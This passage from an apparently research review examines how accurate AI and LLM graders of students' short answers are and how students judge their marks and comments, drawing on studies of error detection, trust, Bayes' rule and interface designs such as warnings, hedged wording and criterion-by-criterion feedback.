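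The word search could have missed corrections phrased in other ways, and the teacher's comments were about twice as long, which left more room for a diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues also did not check whether the comments were true. Their evidence on the scores is firmer. The LLMs scored each answer separately for coverage, reasoning and terminology, but the three scores were highly correlated (0.82 to 0.99). A student who reads that their reasoning was weaker than their terminology may be seeing a single overall judgment reported as three scores.

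The comments in Munich also varied between students who made the same mistake. One question asked students to pick the measures of central tendency from a list, and several left out the mode, the most frequent value. One of them got a comment that named the omission and advised checking every option, while another got definitions of the mean, the median and the mode.

The Munich team then tried to improve the comments, using another mock exam that 25 students took a year later. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues (2025) looked for six elements in comments on nine tasks: a judgement of whether the answer was right, the reason for that judgement, an explanation of the underlying concept, a learning strategy, a way for students to check their own progress, and personal praise. They considered all but the praise desirable. Almost every comment contained the first two, and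 the table shows the share that contained each of the others.

| Set-up | Concept | Strategy | Checking own progress | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the platform's prompt | 4% | 98% | 33% | 24% |
| GPT-4o with the platform's prompt | 23% | 34% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt based on the desired elements | 24% | 90% | 78% | 13% |
| The same prompt plus an example comment | 25% | 96% | 33% | 73% |
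| The same prompt and example, with GPT-4o fine-tuned | 20% | 96% | 43% | 12% |

Changing the prompt helped more than changing the model. The improved prompt without an example had the best balance and the lowest cost, at 0.53 euros for the whole test compared with 14.56 euros for the fine-tuned version. Part of the gain over the platform's prompt is an artefact of a length limit, which cut off some of GPT-4o's comments before they reached any advice.

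No set-up explained the underlying concept in more than about a quarter of its comments. Ippisch and colleagues suggest that an LLM without the course materials has to guess what background a student needs. The rate also depends on the questions. On the first mock exam, GPT-4 explained a concept in 44% of the comments that the team analysed in detail. The researchers counted only whether an element was present, so a false explanation of ordinal data would score as well as a true one. A prompt that asks for more conceptual explanations could therefore also produce more of the errors that students are least likely to notice.

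A broader list of what good feedback needs comes from language teaching. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, describe six dimensions on which L2-Bench, a set of tests for AI systems in language education, judges feedback:

- Diagnostic accuracy: the comment identifies what kind of mistake the learner made, and where.
- Appropriacy: it considers whether the language suits the situation. A job application can be grammatically perfect but too informal.
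- Causes of error: it suggests why the learner made the mistake, for example by carrying over word order from their first language.
- Prioritisation: it concentrates on the mistakes that matter most to this learner now.
- Guidance for improvement: it helps the learner do better next time without simply handing over the answer. A comment might tell a learner that a paragraph has three verbs that do not agree with their subjects and leave the learner to find them.
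- Self-regulation: it encourages learners to set goals and check their own work.

A comment can fail without containing a false statement. If a learner uses the wrong past form of a verb, they may not know the form, may have misunderstood the context or may have overlooked the subject. Each calls for different advice, so a comment that confidently assumes the wrong cause will mislead the learner. Knight and colleagues recommend that systems express uncertainty when several explanations are plausible. They also list correcting every small slip as a failure, because learners then can't tell which errors are important.

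Appropriacy matters less for short answers in science, where the grader should ignore style, but the other five dimensions still apply well. Knight and colleagues describe failure patterns they saw in early tests but do not report how common each was. The full benchmark, *L2-Bench* (2026), has more than 1,000 tasks with model responses, and more than 200 language-teaching practitioners helped validate it. The leading models did well overall, but all had important weaknesses.

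### Learning from feedback that is always wrong

Herklotz and colleagues suggest that an error could even strengthen learning if the student notices it and spends more time on the question. The strongest evidence for this is the mathematics experiment by Steinbach and colleagues, in which learners whose feedback always contained errors gained more than those who got no feedback.

The researchers' explanation is that learners detected the errors and spent longer thinking about the problems. If so, learners who knew more mathematics beforehand should have gained more from wrong feedback, because they were better at recognising it as inaccurate. The researchers found no sign that they did, but with about 63 learners in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

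The gains may also be less general than the test suggested. It had at most two questions for each of the three lessons, and learners answered the same questions before and after practising. The group without feedback also saw the questions twice, so repetition alone can't explain why it gained less. But extra time on the topic could help someone solve a question they remember without helping them solve a new one.

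Faulty feedback may also contain useful parts. A comment with one wrong step can still show the right method, and the holiday-spending comment in Munich had the right final answer. Learners' gains from feedback that "always contained errors" therefore do not show that they can do well when all of it is false.

The experiment's published abstract contradicts itself on whether learners found the faulty feedback useful. According to one sentence, the group with constant errors rated its feedback more useful than the other two feedback groups rated theirs. According to a later sentence, perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. The later version is more likely to be correct, because the researchers use it to argue that learners' impressions are a poor substitute for measuring what they learn. But the contradiction makes the experiment weak evidence about how useful learners find wrong feedback.

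### Errors that learners did not report

In a statistics chatbot experiment by Li, Song and colleagues, participants mostly failed to notice planted errors. These college students and adult learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, and those who were shown errors did much worse on the practice problems.

Tiffany Li, who led the study, told Stevens News why participants missed errors. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. That works for an expert, but a beginner may have no belief about the answer, or a wrong one that the reply confirms. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, partly because it wrote so fluently. Participants who trusted it less reported more errors. People with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers reported fewer. Women lost more than men on the practice problems.

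The 15% probably understates how often participants noticed something odd, since some may not have reported it. In the Illinois survey, almost half of the students later admitted to leaving errors unreported. The experiment was also quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap in practice scores, though the gap is too large to dismiss.

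### Why the two experiments differ

Steinbach and colleagues compared scores from before and after practice, whereas the chatbot participants' scores came from the practice, while they were relying on the chatbot for help. They could have scored badly during practice and still learned something by the end.

How obvious the errors were probably matters too. A learner who finds a mistake in one comment after another soon stops trusting them and works out the problems alone. The chatbot made a specific mistake about the topic at hand, in a confident tone, and participants who had no other reason to doubt it could easily accept it. The mathematics group with errors in half of its feedback was in a similar position, and its gains were not statistically significant. (A follow-up by Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that shorter replies made faulty logic easier to detect.)

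Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to notice inaccurate mathematics feedback in one experiment, and the statistics chatbot's errors harmed them less in the other. Li suggests introducing such chatbots only after students have learned the basics, which would give them some knowledge to check the replies against.

The last difference is that people often ask a chatbot about something they do not know, so they have little to check a false reply against, while the mathematics learners had already attempted the problem and could compare the feedback with their own working. If both explanations are right, a comment that wrongly criticises a right answer should be the easiest to catch, because the student has a reason to object. But that reason is not always enough, since many students in the Illinois survey believed a mistaken "wrong" even though no comment came with it.

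A student who has correctly been marked wrong is more like the chatbot user. They know their answer was wrong, so any conflict between it and the comment looks like part of the correction. The student who miscalculated the holiday spending would have had little reason to question an explanation containing "children = 2". In Munich, most of the faulty comments were on wrong answers.

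## How students decide whether to believe a mark

How much a mark should change a student's mind depends on the grader's error rates and on how sure the student was beforehand. A student who was nearly certain of an answer can reasonably doubt a mark of "wrong", and one who was guessing should not take a "right" as proof. Students in the Illinois programming course readily doubted marks of "wrong". On average, they thought the grader rejected right answers almost five times as often as it did. Most interviewees had never considered that a "right" could be mistaken. A few simple checks could help students judge a mark, but researchers have tested hardly any of them directly.

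### What a mark is worth as evidence

A student can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, to decide whether to believe a mark. Suppose a grader marks 10% of right answers wrong and 15% of wrong answers right, as the Illinois grader did in 2020. A student is 90% sure of an answer, and the grader marks it wrong. Out of 100 answers the student is 90% sure of, 90 would be right and 10 wrong. The grader would mark 9 of the right answers wrong, along with 8.5 of the wrong ones. So 9 of the 17.5 answers marked wrong, or 51%, would be right, and the student should still think the answer slightly more likely to be right than not.

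If p is the student's confidence before seeing the mark, the chance that the answer is right becomes:

- after a "wrong": 0.10p / (0.10p + 0.85(1 − p))
- after a "right": 0.90p / (0.90p + 0.15(1 − p))

| Confidence before the mark | After "right" | After "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 51% |
| 50% | 86% | 11% |
| 20% | 60% | 3% |

A mark of "right" multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 6, and a mark of "wrong" divides them by 8.5. A "wrong" should therefore convince a student who was unsure, but leave a confident one undecided. A student who was only 20% sure of an answer marked "right" still has a 40% chance of being wrong, and so has good reason to read the feedback.

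The calculation assumes that the grader's errors do not depend on the student's confidence. This assumption fails when the same thing misleads both the student and the grader. A student who has picked up the vocabulary of a topic may half believe a wrong answer, and the grader may accept it because of that vocabulary. If the grader passes 40% of such answers instead of 15%, a student who was 50% sure should be 69% sure after a "right", not 86%. Unusual wording has the opposite effect, because the grader may reject right answers. If it rejects 30% of right answers in unusual words, a student who is 90% sure of one and gets a "wrong" should still think it 76% likely to be right.

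The student's confidence also has to be realistic. If the answers that a student calls "90% sure" are right only 70% of the time, a mark of "wrong" should lower the student's confidence to 22%. Few students know the grader's error rates. In the Illinois course, the teacher told the class that the grader was "pretty good" but "not bulletproof", which is true but gives no numbers.

### What students thought the grader was doing

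Without those numbers, students relied on their own theories about the grader. In *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed 49 students and interviewed 22 at the end of the spring 2020 course, asking how they thought the grader worked, how often it was wrong and whether it was fair. The answers it marked counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to care whether it was right. No interviewee reported being below average in the class, so the interviews leave out the weakest students.

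Of the 66 students who offered a theory of how the grader worked, 50 thought that it looked for keywords. They were nearly right, because the grader added up weights for words and word pairs. But only three interviewees mentioned phrases or word order, one suggested that some expressions counted against an answer, and one knew that the grader drew on past students' answers. Most had worked out their theory by trial and error and from the example answers that appeared after each submission.

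Students' theories about the grader shaped how they wrote. Thirteen interviewees imitated the example answers. Eleven thought the grader preferred technical terms from class, such as "concatenate" over "combine words", and four tried to memorise examples or keywords in case the same question came up again. One student wrote long answers to include as many keywords as possible, which worked only some of the time. Because some words had negative weights, longer answers usually scored lower, and the extra words may have lowered this student's marks. Nobody reported tricking the grader successfully, and most interviewees thought doing so would take at least as much effort as answering the question.

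Students who believed the keyword theory could also blame any "wrong" mark on their wording not being on the list. Eight interviewees said that right answers were rejected because the course staff had not thought of every keyword or point of view. They were partly right, because rare wordings did cause errors, but the grader had been trained on hundreds of real answers to each question, which covered most ordinary phrasings. A student who searches the example answers for keywords may also miss what the answers mean. That could be one reason students in the later Illinois experiment called their wrong answers "similar" to the examples.

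### Why students expect one error and overlook the other

Hsu and colleagues asked students to estimate the grader's reliability in four ways. The table compares their average estimates with the true figures.

| | Students' estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers marked wrong | 48% | 10% |
| Wrong answers marked right | 17% | 15% |
| "Wrong" marks that were correct | 55% | 94% |
| "Right" marks that were correct | 85% | 76% |

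Participants estimated on average that the grader marked 17% of wrong answers right, which looks accurate, but 15 of them put the rate at zero. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees had never thought about this kind of error, one had experienced it, and none had heard of it happening to others. The teacher had adjusted the grader to pass wrong answers more often than it rejected right ones, but nine in ten participants thought it did the reverse.

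These beliefs would lead students to misinterpret their marks. Suppose a student is 50% sure of an answer and thinks the grader rejects 48% of right answers. If the answer is marked wrong, the student would conclude that it has a 37% chance of being right, when the true figure is 11%. A student who thinks that wrong answers never pass would take every answer marked right as proven correct.

Hsu and colleagues suggest three reasons for the overestimate. People quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than a person would, and they may remember those mistakes best. Students also hear each other's complaints. Seven interviewees based their estimates partly on what classmates had said, and students with a bad experience are the most likely to post on the course forum. Finally, students may be unable to tell when a correct answer has been marked wrong.

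A worked example shows how much this last reason could explain. The true figures in the table imply that about 35% of answers were right, or 350 out of 1,000. The grader would reject 35 of these and 552 of the 650 wrong answers, and pass the other 98 wrong ones. Suppose students believed that half of the 552 were really right, and never doubted the 98 that passed. They would think that 724 answers were right and that the grader had rejected 311 of them, or 43%. That is close to their actual estimate of 48%, even though the example leaves out any effect of complaints or bad memories.

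Students usually hand in answers they think are right, so they have more reason to question a mark of "wrong" than a mark of "right". This explains why wrong answers marked right go unseen. EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, an essay by a teacher, describes students who came forward when the tool had docked points because a screenshot cut off part of the page. The teacher noticed that a student will challenge the AI "long before he'll challenge me". All of the essay's examples are of lost points.

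Students in the Illinois study did care about undeserved passes once interviewers raised the subject. Thirteen of the 22 thought it unfair that others could get credit for wrong answers, and six thought that such marks could mislead people. But discontent was linked to the fear of losing deserved marks. Students who thought the grader rejected right answers more often were more likely to call its use unfair and to be dissatisfied with it on exams. Their estimates had no clear link with satisfaction on homework, where they could try again. Hsu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They examined 32 possible relationships and accepted a fairly high risk of chance findings. It is also possible that disliking the questions led students to guess higher error rates.

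By autumn 2021, the teacher was doing more to prepare students. Several lectures covered real student errors and explained that most apparent grading mistakes were not mistakes, and students practised marking sample answers. In Li and colleagues' experiment that term, participants estimated on average that the grader rejected 29% to 37% of right answers and passed 10% or 11% of wrong ones. The first estimate was lower than in 2020 but still far too high, and participants still thought the grader rejected right answers more often than it passed wrong ones. These were different students, so the lectures may not be the reason for the change.

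### Telling students how the grader works

Hsu and colleagues recommended telling students more about the grader. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, tested this with students in an introductory programming course for non-majors. In an extra-credit activity near the end of term, a GPT-4 grader marked and commented on the students' explanations of code. The researchers randomly assigned 81 students to receive information about the grader and 74 to a control group that was told only that the activity used an AI grader.

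Students in the informed group read a short statement explaining that the researchers had developed the grader with past students' answers, that it was about as accurate as human graders, and that it judged overall meaning rather than looking for keywords. They also read that the grader was occasionally wrong, so they should feel free to reword answers it rejected. After a quiz to check that they had understood, they saw the grader's past accuracy on each short-answer question and the number of student answers used to calculate it.

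Afterwards, students rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The informed group agreed more strongly than the control group that the grading had been accurate (0.90 on average, compared with 0.59). It also rated the comments as slightly more helpful (0.85 compared with 0.66), though that difference could be due to chance. Informed students were no more willing to have the grader mark their exams (0.78 compared with 0.84). Both groups were almost exactly neutral, on average, about whether they would rather wait a week for a person's feedback.

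Even the gain in perceived accuracy is uncertain. It was the only significant difference among nine questions, and nine unrelated questions would produce at least one such difference by chance about a third of the time. The students were also comparing a new grader that wrote comments with their usual one, which gave only a verdict. Orgill and colleagues suggest that the new grader's novelty and greater familiarity with AI may explain why both groups were more positive than students in earlier studies.

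The experiment did not test whether informed students were better at spotting wrong marks, and the statement could have made them worse at it. It led students to think the grader was more accurate, but gave advice only for those whose answers had been rejected. It did not mention that the grader might accept a wrong answer, which is the error students were already likely to overlook. The accuracy figures were also less certain than they looked. The researchers aimed to check the grader on at least 20 student answers per question. If it marked 17 out of 20 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

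Denying that the grader looked for keywords is also too simple, because LLM graders sometimes rely on them. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) tested an AI grader on prompts that school pupils had written for a chatbot. The grader was 92% accurate on average, but some of its errors came from giving too much weight to some keywords and ignoring others. Wu and colleagues found similar signs in Mixtral. So a student who suspects that an answer was marked right only for its vocabulary may be correct.

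Transparency did not change what students complained about. In written comments, 13 of 44 students in the control group and 14 of 53 in the informed group said the grader was too strict. One student said it was too lenient, in reply to a question about positive experiences.

### Ratings, trust and reliance

Studies of AI feedback often ask students whether it was accurate, but the answers are useful only if students can judge accuracy. Allen, Shanker and Rebello (2025), in *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores*, had GPT-4o mark short physics arguments at a large American university. Students answered a multiple-choice question about energy, then explained their reasoning in at least 50 words, without numbers or formulae. A week or two later, they saw a score out of 5 and a comment, and rated the comment's usefulness and accuracy in return for bonus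 points.

| | Harder quiz (730 students) | Easier quiz (565 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who chose the right option | 47% | 76% |
| Average score for their arguments | 2.14 | 2.77 |
| Average score for the other students' arguments | 1.12 | 2.53 |

On both quizzes, most students called the feedback "mostly useful" and "mostly accurate", and those who had chosen the wrong option rated it much like those who had chosen the right one. Allen and colleagues see this as a very promising sign that students find the feedback useful and reliable. Students with low scores did not dismiss the comments, which is encouraging. But the researchers had not yet compared the LLM's scores or comments with a person's, so the feedback's accuracy was unknown. LLM comments tend to contain more mistakes when the student's answer is wrong, as in the Munich and Saudi exams. The similar ratings may therefore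 mean that students missed such mistakes, or that the mistakes were too rare to affect ratings on a four-point scale.

Students may rate feedback highly without learning much from it. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), learners on a course for tutors overwhelmingly rated the LLM's explanations as helpful, but only two of the seven lessons showed a significant learning benefit.

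Students often say that they trust people more than software. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that pupils in a school pilot liked immediate feedback but were sceptical of grading by AI alone. Students' reasons for preferring one grader to another do not always concern accuracy. In *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026), students compared AI grading of their projects with a teaching assistant's. One preferred the assistant because there was "no chance of AI hallucination", while some preferred the AI because it was clearer or had given them a higher score.

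Students may accept marks from a grader they say they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students compared correct and incorrect explanations from people and from an AI. They trusted the human experts more but relied more on the AI, because it was always available and they did not have to worry about looking foolish. Eight students are too few to establish a general pattern.

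Students also excuse mistakes. In the tutoring experiment by Vu and colleagues, where the same person played both the "human" and the "AI" tutor, 14 of the 27 students commented on real or apparent tutor errors or on strict standards for wording. A mistake lowered their opinion of the tutor, but they usually played it down, especially if the tutor corrected it. One student said the supposed AI "doesn't remember a lot", and another excused the supposed human because "We humans make mistakes". Students who excuse a mistake may not ask which other marks were wrong.

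### Steps a student can take

A student can start by judging how likely their answer is to be right before looking at the mark, since Bayes' rule needs a starting level of confidence. Someone who sees "right" first can easily believe they were sure all along. A rough judgement, such as nearly certain, unsure or guessing, is enough. Nobody seems to have tested this step on short-answer marks. Li and colleagues had all their interviewees rate their confidence in each answer, so they had no comparison group.

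The next step is to compare the answer with the reference answer or example answers point by point. Suppose the code counts the even numbers in a list, and the student wrote "it adds up the even numbers in the list". The two descriptions look nearly the same on a quick reading because both mention the even numbers in a list. But the student's answer gives the wrong operation, so a mark of "right" would be a mistake. The student should compare meanings, asking whether each difference changes what the code is said to do or leaves a reader unsure.

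One of Vu and colleagues' students caught an error in this way. The student had written that some code copied a list "disposing non-string variables", when it actually disposed of the strings. The tutor accepted the answer, and the student noticed the error only after the tutor showed the example answers. But many students in the Illinois experiment read the examples and still missed their mistakes. No experiment has compared reading point by point with ordinary reading.

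If the mark still looks doubtful, the student can write down which criterion is in dispute, for example "the rubric asks for the input, and I said 'the list'". Li and colleagues propose a checklist of criteria for students who disagree with a mark of "wrong", but they did not test it. The closest evidence comes from a study of AI writing suggestions, *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students in a data science course received eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and about half, chosen at random, also had to write a short reason for each decision.

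| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

Students who only had to accept or reject AI suggestions accepted most of the flawed ones, even though a note on the screen said that AI content can include mistakes. Students who also had to write reasons were more selective, but they still accepted four in ten flawed suggestions, often with a remark as thin as "worth adding". Writing reasons did not clearly make them reject good advice, as the difference for sound suggestions could be chance. Many students lacked the knowledge to see the flaw, as would a student who doesn't know why an answer is wrong. These results may not carry over to marks, because a mark judges the student's own work.

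Students can also have an AI write the reasons for them. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) classified a third of students' essays about AI feedback as probably AI-generated. Among the relatively few essays that reflected on the feedback critically, the share was 51%. Using AI this way doesn't help a student check a mark, but a teacher who requires written reasons should expect some students to do it.

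The last step is to check the mark against a source that does not depend on the grader. For the even-numbers question, the student could run the code on the list 2, 3, 4, which would return 2 if the code counts the even numbers and 6 if it adds them. In other subjects, the source might be a textbook or a teacher, but not a second chatbot, which may well make the same mistake. For the students who programmed a square spiral, the source was the drawing on the screen. But the experiment with the faulty statistics chatbot showed that students who have such a source do not always use it well.

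## Interface designs that help students question feedback

Students often skip the checks that would expose a wrong mark, so designers have tried building some of these checks into the interface. Researchers have tested warnings, disclaimers, hedged wording, shorter replies and several ways of making students judge for themselves. Most of these designs changed what students did, but few clearly improved what they learned. Nearly all the tests used chatbots, tutoring programs or writing assistants. The only 2026 experiment on a short-answer grader seems to be by Orgill and colleagues, who told students how the grader worked and measured their opinions of it. The design that most directly targets wrong answers marked right is still a proposal. It would list each criterion with the words in the answer that met it.

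### General warnings

The simplest design is a sentence saying that the software can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a warning in autumn 2025 with 252 seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised systems of linear equations with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. A message popped up each of the three times the program introduced a new method. Some pupils, chosen at random, were told that Maddox "can make mistakes" and that they should think critically about the guidance. The others were told only to read Maddox's messages carefully. Since both groups got a message, any difference between them came from the warning.

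The warned pupils asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. They made about as many errors and took about as long. The experiment shows that a warning can change behaviour, but not that it helps pupils catch errors, because the researchers wrote all of Maddox's hints in advance and none contained a mistake. The warning's effect on learning is also unknown, since class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test.

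Asking for more hints may not be an improvement. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have doubted the feedback and wanted it clarified, or may have become less sure of themselves. Either way, they were asking for help from the fox they had been told to doubt. Pupils who clicked through the hints to reach a solution would also have raised the average number of hints.

A general warning such as "The grader can make mistakes" also doesn't specify which kind of error to expect. Illinois students mostly expected the grader to reject right answers, and this warning would probably only remind them of that. A more useful warning would tell students how often an answer marked right is actually wrong, which is the error they overlooked. In the invented class of 1,000 answers, it could read "About one in ten answers marked right is wrong."

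Li and colleagues, who ran the Illinois experiment with planted errors, considered such warnings, as well as extra credit for students who find a wrong answer marked right. They doubted that either would work for everyone, because examining a positive mark goes against students' instincts. In the statistics chatbot experiment by Li, Song and colleagues, most participants failed to report errors even though they were paid to, which supports the doubt about rewards.

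### Disclaimers in a tutor's replies

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, describes a spring 2024 experiment that put the warning in a GPT-4 tutor's replies. In a database course at a Canadian university, 199 students first answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The question had five options, and students had to select all the correct ones. For one group, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

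The tutor was bad at this question, so the experiment ended up testing how students handle poor advice. After consulting it, students lost an average of 0.10 of a mark out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they explained themselves more carefully. None of them mentioned the reminders in their comments afterwards.

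Bo and colleagues also showed some students the instructions they had given the tutor, either in full or as a short summary of its goals. This did not protect students' scores, though those who read the full instructions gained less confidence than those who read an unrelated text. Reading about the tutor's goals made students expect more help from it at first, but their opinion of it fell further once they had used it. Being open about a system can reduce trust later if it raises expectations that the system does not meet.

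Many students wanted guaranteed accuracy, references to the course material, or a percentage showing how sure the tutor was of each answer, rather than a disclaimer. One wanted an assurance that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". A disclaimer instead makes the student responsible for checking. Students could reasonably resent that when their teacher chose the grader and the marks count.

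GPT-4 is far behind current models, which would probably make fewer mistakes on the same question. Bo and colleagues expected disclaimers to lose their effect as students got used to them. Tao and colleagues' experiment on writing suggestions also suggests that a familiar note does little, since students who only had to click "accept" or "reject" accepted most of the flawed suggestions despite such a note.

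### Hedged wording and shorter replies

In the follow-up to the statistics chatbot experiment, Li, Song and colleagues gave some learners a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply and others a chatbot that wrote less. This was also a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Shorter replies helped learners detect errors of logic. A reader has to keep two steps in mind to notice that one does not follow from the other, which is easier in a short reply. A false definition probably sounds as plausible in a short reply as in a long one. Learners with the shorter replies did not consult other sources any more often. Automated graders could still keep their comments short, even if this only helps students notice faulty reasoning, because short comments have no downside for students and take less time to read.

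Learners whose chatbot always sounded unsure were less likely to adopt its wrong replies, but the effects on learning were mixed. A learner who rejects a wrong reply avoids a false belief but may not find the right answer, and one who stops using the chatbot also loses its good replies. Li, Song and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's signal of uncertainty needs to be more credible, and that learners need a reason to keep working when they stop relying on the chatbot.

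Hedging every comment does not help students tell false comments from true ones. Suppose a grader writes 1,000 comments and 100 of them are false. If it hedges them all, a hedged comment has a 10% chance of being false, the same as if it had hedged none. If it instead hedges 60 of the 100 false comments and only 90 of the 900 true ones, 40% of the 150 hedged comments are false, compared with fewer than 5% of the other 850, so students know which comments to check first.

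Selective hedging also makes the 40 unhedged false comments harder to catch, because students will take plain wording as an assurance. It requires a grader that can identify which of its comments are doubtful. Even then, students may not act on the hedges, as the roller coaster study found with its confidence column.

### Answering before seeing the AI's output

Another approach is to have students do the work themselves before they see the AI's version, so that they can compare the two. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* with 97 graduate students in an online data science course. Each student saw a faulty program beside a correct one and wrote a hint to help the faulty program's author fix it without giving away the solution. The researchers randomly assigned students to write the hint alone, to write it with a GPT-4 hint available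 on request, or to write their own hint first and then revise it after seeing GPT-4's. Students in both AI groups knew that the AI's hints could be incorrect or incomplete.

| | Alone | AI on request | Own hint first, then AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that identified none of the mistakes | 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median time, first week | 11 minutes | 12 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Median time, second week | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
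| Average score on the final test (out of 10) | 5.70 | 4.75 | 5.67 |

Students who wrote first and revised later produced significantly better hints than those who worked alone, but the experiment could not show that they did better than students with AI on request. The differences on the final test could easily be due to chance, since the comparison included only 55 students. Writing first took more than twice as long in the first week, but most of the extra time had disappeared by the second, perhaps because students had become quicker or were putting in less effort.

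Students still deferred to the AI after writing their own hints. About half improved their hints after seeing GPT-4's, but 39% made changes that harmed the hint in some way, sometimes alongside improvements. One student had asked the program's author, "Are you sure you are taking the right column?", but then replaced the question with a hint that named the correct column. Another deleted a correct fix, possibly because GPT-4 had not mentioned it. When GPT-4 missed a mistake, students in both AI groups usually missed it too, even one as simple as rounding to five decimal places against the instructions.

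The database students in Bo and colleagues' experiment also answered on their own before consulting the tutor, and their scores still fell. Writing their own answer first gives students something to compare with the AI's response, but students who trust the AI more will abandon their answer.

Short-answer grading already has this order, because students write their answers before they see a mark. But they usually don't judge those answers themselves before the mark appears. A homework page could show the example answers first, ask "Does your answer say the same thing?", and only then show the grader's mark. Students would then compare the answers before a "right" could persuade them to skip the comparison. Nobody seems to have tested this with an automated grader. The extra step would add time to every question, including those the student answered correctly.

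### A correct answer without a verdict

A page can also give feedback without a mark. *From belief to evidence* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this. Undergraduates learning Chinese practised a grammatical structure through tasks such as telling a robot to do a chore. After each answer, one group saw a correct sample answer, another saw an explanation of the grammar, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The table shows how much each group's average score, out of 100, changed from its level before practice.

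| Feedback | Same day | Next day | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +7.6 | +8.9 | +8.2 |
| Correct answer | +16.9 | +25.0 | +18.2 |
| Explanation | +1.8 | +8.3 | −7.2 |
| Both | +1.7 | +5.2 | +1.1 |

Students shown only the correct answer scored highest on every test, but the groups had only 15 to 22 students. The only clear difference between two groups was on the next day's test, when these students outscored those shown only the explanation. Their lead over students shown both, or given no feedback, could be chance. Students spent about seven seconds less reading a correct answer than reading both. In a survey for the same study, 86% of 56 instructors had expected showing both to work best.

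This study gave every student the same general explanation of the grammar, so its result is weak evidence about comments on one student's particular mistake. The feedback also contained no errors. The study is relevant to automated grading because a sample answer checked once by a teacher is equally accurate for every student, while a grader may be right about one student's answer and wrong about the next. Showing a sample answer without a verdict also rules out false positives. But students then have to do all the judging, which many Illinois students did badly even with the example answers in front of them. The design also suits only practice, since exams need a mark.

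### Prompts that are part of the task

Optional help goes largely unused. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a platform where university students write practice questions and other study materials for their classmates. The study covered 13,037 students and 51,296 pieces of work. In the first version, students could ask for AI comments on a draft and read them on the page. In the second, they got no comments but could open a chat with an AI assistant. The third showed comments and prompted students to select the suggestions worth pursuing, which they could then discuss with the assistant.

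| Version | Drafts edited after the AI's help | Classmates' rating of the final work (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments to read | 14.1% | 4.19 |
| Optional assistant | 0.1% | 4.24 |
| Comments to select and discuss | 26.2% | 4.33 |

Students opened the optional assistant for only 1% of their drafts. When the page prompted them to select suggestions, they did so for 63% of drafts. They also edited nearly twice as many drafts as students who could only read the comments, but their work improved only slightly.

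The researchers did not assign students to versions at random but ran each version in a different semester. The last version also used a newer model, GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-4o mini, so better comments may explain some of the gain. The study counted edits without checking whether the suggestions were sound, and a student who acts on more suggestions may act on more bad ones. Students were a little more confident in their work with the third version, but the study did not measure whether that confidence was justified.

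An optional "report an error" button helps only if students already suspect an error, and students in the Illinois survey hardly ever used theirs when a wrong answer was marked right. Interfaces can also make accepting feedback easier than checking it. Tao and colleagues point out that writing assistants typically list many suggestions and then offer to apply them all, so students can accept everything with one click but must decide on each suggestion if they want to choose among them. Similarly, a page that shows "Correct" above a "Next" button makes it easier to move on than to check the mark.

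Human–computer interaction researchers call steps that interrupt this kind of quick acceptance "cognitive forcing functions". The written reasons in Tao and colleagues' experiment are an example. They made students more selective, but students seem unlikely to write one after every homework question.

### Criterion-by-criterion feedback

Li and colleagues propose that a positive mark should show which criteria the answer met and which of the student's words met them, instead of a tick. Their sample message says that the grader "thinks your answer unambiguously specifies the inputs" and quotes the words "list x". They have not tested the idea.

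An invented answer shows why it might work. The code counts the even numbers in a list called x, and a student writes "it adds up the even numbers in list x". The grader wrongly marks the answer right. With ordinary feedback, the student sees "Correct" and moves on. With criterion-by-criterion feedback, the student sees this:

| What the answer must say | Grader's verdict | Your words |
|---|---|---|
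| What the input is: list x | met | "list x" |
| Which items the code uses: the even numbers | met | "the even numbers" |
| What the code does with them: counts them | met | "adds up" |

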